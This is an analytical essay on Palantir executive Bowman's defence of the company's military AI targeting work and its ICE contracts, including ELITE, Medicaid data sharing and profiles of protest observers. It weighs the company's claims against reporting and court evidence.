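Senior US officials have said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. The finding of overreliance is credible but depends on officials' accounts of a review that is not public. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an AI model mistook the school for a military building, or that a fault in Palantir's software caused the strike. There is no evidence that Bowman worked on the system's use in Iran.

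The strike nevertheless exposes a weakness in his position, because a human decision protects civilians only if the person making it has current information and enough time to question the target. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

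Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut 90% of the staff who help commanders compile no-strike lists and confirm that targets are military.

Better software might have helped. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any discrepancies. Palantir had argued in 2023 that military AI should prioritize information about possible civilian harm, so it would be fair to judge Maven by that standard.

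### The civilian-protection pitch

By November 2026, Palantir was making civilian protection a selling point. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this emphasis to the difficulties the company expected in a divided Washington after Democrats won control of Congress. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* that the company also hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser that month.

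The timing suggests a political motive, but the argument is older. Bowman signed the 2023 letter saying that AI could reduce targeting errors. He also signed the March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in which Palantir referred to building humanitarian law into its defence software. It is not known whether he had any part in the November pitch.

The evidence so far does not support the claim that AI targeting has protected civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no sign that Project Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The version of the investigation published by Airwars, which records civilian casualties, focuses on early military AI in Somalia, so it is weaker evidence about the software Palantir sells today. A rise in deaths after AI was introduced also does not prove that AI caused the rise.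 A better test would compare civilian harm per strike with and without Maven, under similar rules of engagement.

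## The dispute over Palantir's work for US immigration enforcement

On 11 April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for selecting people to deport, organising their removal and tracking who leaves voluntarily. ICE held no competition. It cited an urgent need and claimed that only Palantir could deliver without unacceptable delay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025). A renewal in September brought the total to about $60 million. The contract was small relative to Palantir's 2024 revenue of $2.87 billion, but it ended a limit on the company's work that Bowman had personally defended.

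### The limit Bowman had defended

ICE has two main law enforcement branches. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursues cross-border crime such as trafficking and money laundering, while Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) arrests, detains and deports people. Palantir has worked for HSI since 2011, and for years it answered critics by pointing out that it did not work for ERO.

Bowman made this case to Amnesty International in a letter he signed in September 2020. In it, Palantir (2020) said it had "purposefully declined" contracts with ERO and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) because of the risk of serious human rights violations at the border and disproportionate enforcement inside the country. Bowman said he was among the employees who disliked HSI's growing role in workplace immigration enforcement, but noted that only 1,525 of HSI's 44,069 arrests in 2018 were civil arrests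 of undocumented workers. He also accepted that Palantir had moral obligations when choosing customers and supporting their use of its software.

Bowman was defending Palantir's work for ICE years before the 2026 dispute. In June 2022, he again defended the HSI contracts, this time by citing the branch's rescue of child exploitation victims (Bowman, 2022).

Palantir told staff that it made the change in 2025 because public opinion on immigration had shifted and President Trump had ordered HSI itself to put immigration enforcement first. That July the company told Amnesty that its expanded work "directly serves ERO's mission". It added that a federal contractor should not set government policy and was "not an oversight authority". Amnesty removed the signatory's name from the copy it published, so the words cannot be attributed to Bowman.

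In *Palantir* (2025), which contains both sides of the correspondence, Amnesty International agrees that companies should not set government policy, but argues that they must avoid contributing to abuses and should consider leaving if they cannot influence the customer. Amnesty withdrew a claim about ImmigrationOS's ability to gather open-source intelligence after Palantir objected.

In 2020, Bowman objected to what ERO might do to people. Neither of Palantir's reasons addresses that concern, and an election does not reduce the risk. In his March 2026 letter to EFF, he presents the new work as a continuation of Palantir's support for ICE and does not mention the earlier refusal.

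### Questions from staff

In May 2025, 13 former employees, including one from Bowman's team, published a letter accusing Palantir's leaders of being complicit in "normalizing authoritarianism". GBH's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025) reports that 13 is a tiny share of a workforce of 4,000. However, the company asks most departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and many still own its stock, so the number who spoke out is a poor measure of how many agreed with the letter.

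The dispute grew after federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis in January 2026. Futurism, summarising WIRED's reporting, reported that employees asked on the company's Slack whether Palantir was involved and whether it could put pressure on ICE. One asked about asylum seekers agents had detained despite having no criminal record and no order to leave. Staff had been learning about the company's ICE contracts from the news.

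TechStory names Bowman as the leader who responded. His team updated an internal page about the work, where they acknowledged reports that ICE had racially profiled people and deported citizens. They maintained that Palantir's technology was reducing risks and that ICE was committed to avoiding the unlawful detention of US citizens. That commitment concerned only citizens, so it did not address the employee's question about asylum seekers.

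Staff also asked whether ICE could use the software for purposes outside its contracts. An executive, whom Futurism does not name, replied that Palantir does not police every use of its platform and that there will always be "bad apples".

According to WIRED, Bowman then recorded a long conversation about the work with Alex Karp, the chief executive, and circulated it to staff. In February, employees held a session without Bowman's knowledge, at which a member of his team made the remark about a "sufficiently malicious customer". WIRED also reported that a later "hack week" produced additional controls. Such controls could make it harder for an individual officer to misuse the software, but the remark was about misuse by the customer itself.

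Despite these efforts, staff were complaining by April that leaders met criticism with "philosophical soliloquies and redirection", Nusca (2026) reports in *Palantir staff reportedly question company’s commitment to civil liberties*. A former employee said that Palantir's people were supposed to prevent such abuses and now seemed to be enabling them. The complaints are good evidence that staff lacked information, but they do not establish how ICE used the software.

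### The foundation's questions

EFF's exchange with Palantir began with ELITE, the tool ICE uses to find people's addresses. In January 2026, EFF drew attention to reporting by 404 Media, a technology news site, that ELITE maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and scores how likely the address is to be current. Some addresses came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. EFF objected to the government using records for purposes unrelated to why it collected them. Bowman's team built its purpose-based access controls to enforce much the same principle.

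Palantir published a rebuttal and spoke to EFF on 2 February. EFF then sent detailed questions based on Palantir's human rights policy, which refers to the rights to security and privacy in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Palantir has also endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for harms linked to their products, use their influence to reduce them and explain publicly what they have done.

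EFF asked what checks Palantir had made before it first contracted with ICE, how it reviewed the work afterwards and what it had done about reports of misuse. It also asked whether the company had used contract terms, outside oversight or the threat of leaving to prevent harm. Other critics wanted an independent answer to similar questions, including New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who asked the company's board for one in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*.

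Bowman's eight-page reply of 6 March makes five main claims but does not describe any review of the ICE contract or any change that followed from one. He attributes the lack of detail to confidentiality. EFF accepts that Palantir must keep some things secret, but argues that it could have said how often it reviews the contracts, who does so and how the findings reach the board, none of which would reveal anything about an ICE operation.

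### Does staying protect rights better than leaving?

In the letter, Palantir (2026) argues that rights such as security and privacy often conflict, and that the institutions responsible for both need good technology. It concludes that suppliers who care about privacy should work with these institutions even when the work is controversial. Bowman adds that the company held more than 15 long discussions with human rights organisations and others in the first weeks of 2026.

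This argument has some merit, because ICE would still deport people without Palantir and might do so with worse records. The letter says that ELITE's data helps officers check whether a court has blocked someone's removal or whether the person has a status that protects them. If officers make that check before an arrest, the software could prevent some unlawful detentions.

But the argument only works if Palantir influences what ICE does, and the letter contains no example of such influence. Amnesty had already challenged the company in August 2025 to show that staying had led to better outcomes. Palantir's other statements suggest that it has given up much of its influence, since it declines to scrutinise the executive branch or police every use of its platform. Its refusal to work with ERO in 2020 shows that it once considered withdrawal a reasonable way to protect rights.

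Palantir says it treats the law as a minimum, but the code of conduct it rewrote in March 2025 relies more on the law than the old one did. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the old code promised not to contribute to unfair treatment based on a list of traits that included national origin and citizenship, while the new one refers to characteristics protected by federal, state or local laws. A person familiar with the change said Palantir made it in response to Trump's orders on diversity and that it had nothing to do with ICE.

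### Separate systems and the "master database"

Bowman writes that each customer's copy of the software is legally, technically and operationally separate, so a contract with one department does not give other departments access to its data. He also denies that Palantir is building a master database to unify records across the federal government.

EFF replies that it never alleged a single database. It is concerned that an ICE officer can search records from many sources through one screen, which for the officer may amount to the same thing. Bowman's denial is about where the data is stored, so it doesn't address EFF's concern about what ICE can do with it. Keeping databases separate still matters to engineers, because each can have its own access rules and a breach of one need not expose the rest, but it matters much less to someone whose address an officer finds.

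Separation also doesn't prevent one agency from giving data to another. Bowman acknowledges that ICE can add "limited data" from other departments under sharing agreements. In December 2025 a federal judge allowed health officials to give ICE certain details from Medicaid records about immigrants without lawful status. But in January the officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally.

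ICE then passed the data to Palantir, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). The states that had sued asked how the government had made sure its contractors deleted the file. Officials replied that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and then deleted it from the chat. Palantir said it had purged the data on the government's instructions. ICE later found that half a dozen of its own users still had copies, and admitted it could not be certain of finding every version.

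The health officials and ICE were responsible for the improper sharing, and NHPR does not report that the file was loaded into ELITE. There is no evidence that Bowman knew about it when he wrote in March. But the episode weakens his assurance that legal agreements and technical barriers control how data moves, because staff bypassed both by sending a file in a chat. The limits also remained in dispute, and Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that the judge ordered 22 states and the administration to agree on the scope of his injunction.

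ICE has meanwhile kept adding to the data it holds on Palantir's software. In August 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that the agency wanted to connect a Palantir system to records from LexisNexis, which sells personal data to police. In October, ICE cancelled a $5 million to $10 million competition for a system that tracks visa screening and chose Palantir's Foundry instead, without giving a price, schedule or reason for the choice (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*). Neither step creates a database for the whole federal government, so Bowman's denial may still be accurate, but both give ICE access to more kinds of records about people.

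### Whom ICE looks for with ELITE

Bowman describes ELITE as a tool for "prioritized enforcement" that finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. He rejects the description of it as a way to find places where many potential detainees live.

An ICE officer gave a different account under oath in an Oregon court in December 2025. In testimony quoted by the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026), the officer compared the app to Google Maps and said it drew on "all kinds of sources". Citing the same case, EFF reports that agents used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps. EFF also cites a leaked user guide with instructions to switch off filters in order to display every target in a "Special Operations" dataset.

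The two accounts could both be true. Palantir may have designed ELITE to find individuals, and ICE may have used it to choose neighbourhoods. A map that can show one person's address can show thousands, and anyone who zooms out will see the clusters. But the filter matters for deciding who is responsible. If the guide is accurate, the product included an option to see everyone at once, so officers did not have to hack or misuse it to do so.

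Bowman's wording is also broader than his examples. He says the tool locates "known foreign nationals who meet criteria for removal", who include many people with no criminal record. EFF notes that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people with neither a criminal history nor a removal order. This is strong evidence about ICE's conduct but weaker evidence about ELITE, since officers can stop someone in the street without looking up an address.

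The address scores can also send officers to the wrong home, even when the scores are accurate. If officers visit 50 homes that each have an accurate score of 80%, about ten will not be the home of the person they want. The officer in Oregon said that the app could show 100% and still be wrong.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE in a third way. It calls ELITE's output standardised address data that should not be the main basis for legally significant decisions (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026, *From Records to Raids*). That description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category of AI, which has stricter safeguards. The description is hard to reconcile with the testimony, because choosing where to conduct a raid largely determines whom officers will meet. The public still has little information on how accurate ELITE is or how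 people review its results.

### Audit logs and the missing privacy assessment

The letter's last main claim is that permanent audit logs support accountability. They do so only if someone acts on what they record, and reporting later in 2026 raised doubts about whether ICE was doing even the more basic task of deciding who should have access.

*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), published in The Intercept in September, reported that new deportation officers could use ELITE before they had passed background checks. ICE had added more than 12,000 employees in a rapid hiring campaign. Five officials in different regions said that every deportation officer's phone came with the app, and that officers without completed checks were still working in their areas. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus.

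Palantir says that customers manage access to their own data, so ICE is mainly responsible for this failure. But one of the main purposes of Palantir's access controls is to keep sensitive records from people without clearance. Either ICE did not require clearance for ELITE or it did not enforce the requirement.

Loftus also found that the government had never published a legally required privacy assessment of ELITE. Such an assessment explains what personal data a system uses and how the agency will protect it. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse. DHS may have written an assessment and kept it private, but then outsiders could not use it to check the agency's conduct.

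The government is responsible for publishing these documents, but Bowman said in his 2020 letter that his team was working with ICE's privacy office to correct assessments of two older systems. He believed the assessments wrongly suggested that ERO used Palantir's software. No published evidence shows whether the team pressed ICE for an assessment of ELITE, a tool that ERO does use.

### Observers in the case system

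Some ICE officers had told people filming them that they would be added to a database of "domestic terrorists". In the March letter, Bowman said Palantir had no part in any such database and was not aware of one. ICE's acting director and the homeland security secretary also told Congress in February and March that there was no database of citizens or protesters.

In a Maine lawsuit, observers of immigration operations have since made the narrower allegation that an agent entered their details into Investigative Case Management, the system Palantir built for HSI's case files. McKay (2026) reports in *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* that the agent allegedly created profiles of six people and labelled two of them a "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor". He also allegedly told one plaintiff, who is married to another, that people who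 did such things might end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist.

DHS calls the claim "meritless" and denies that it runs a database of domestic terrorists. But the government itself counts eight profiles, two more than the plaintiffs allege, so both sides seem to agree that some profiles exist. In its motion to dismiss, the government argued that these were isolated incidents that DHS policy forbids, and that they did not amount to unconstitutional retaliation. McKay reports no court ruling on the allegations.

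Bowman's denial could still be literally true even if the plaintiffs are right, because almost any case management software would let an officer open a file on a protester and type a label, without a special feature for tracking protesters. Nothing in the lawsuit, as McKay describes it, suggests that Palantir designed such a feature or knew about the profiles.

In its reply to Bowman, EFF had asked more broadly what Palantir had done to stop ICE from using its tools against people exercising their right to free speech. One possible safeguard would be to require agents to state a legal basis before opening a profile, and to have a second person review profiles of people who are not suspects. Palantir already sells prompts that require users to justify sensitive actions, but it has not said whether ICE uses them in the case system, or whether anyone checking the audit logs noticed the profiles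 before the observers sued.
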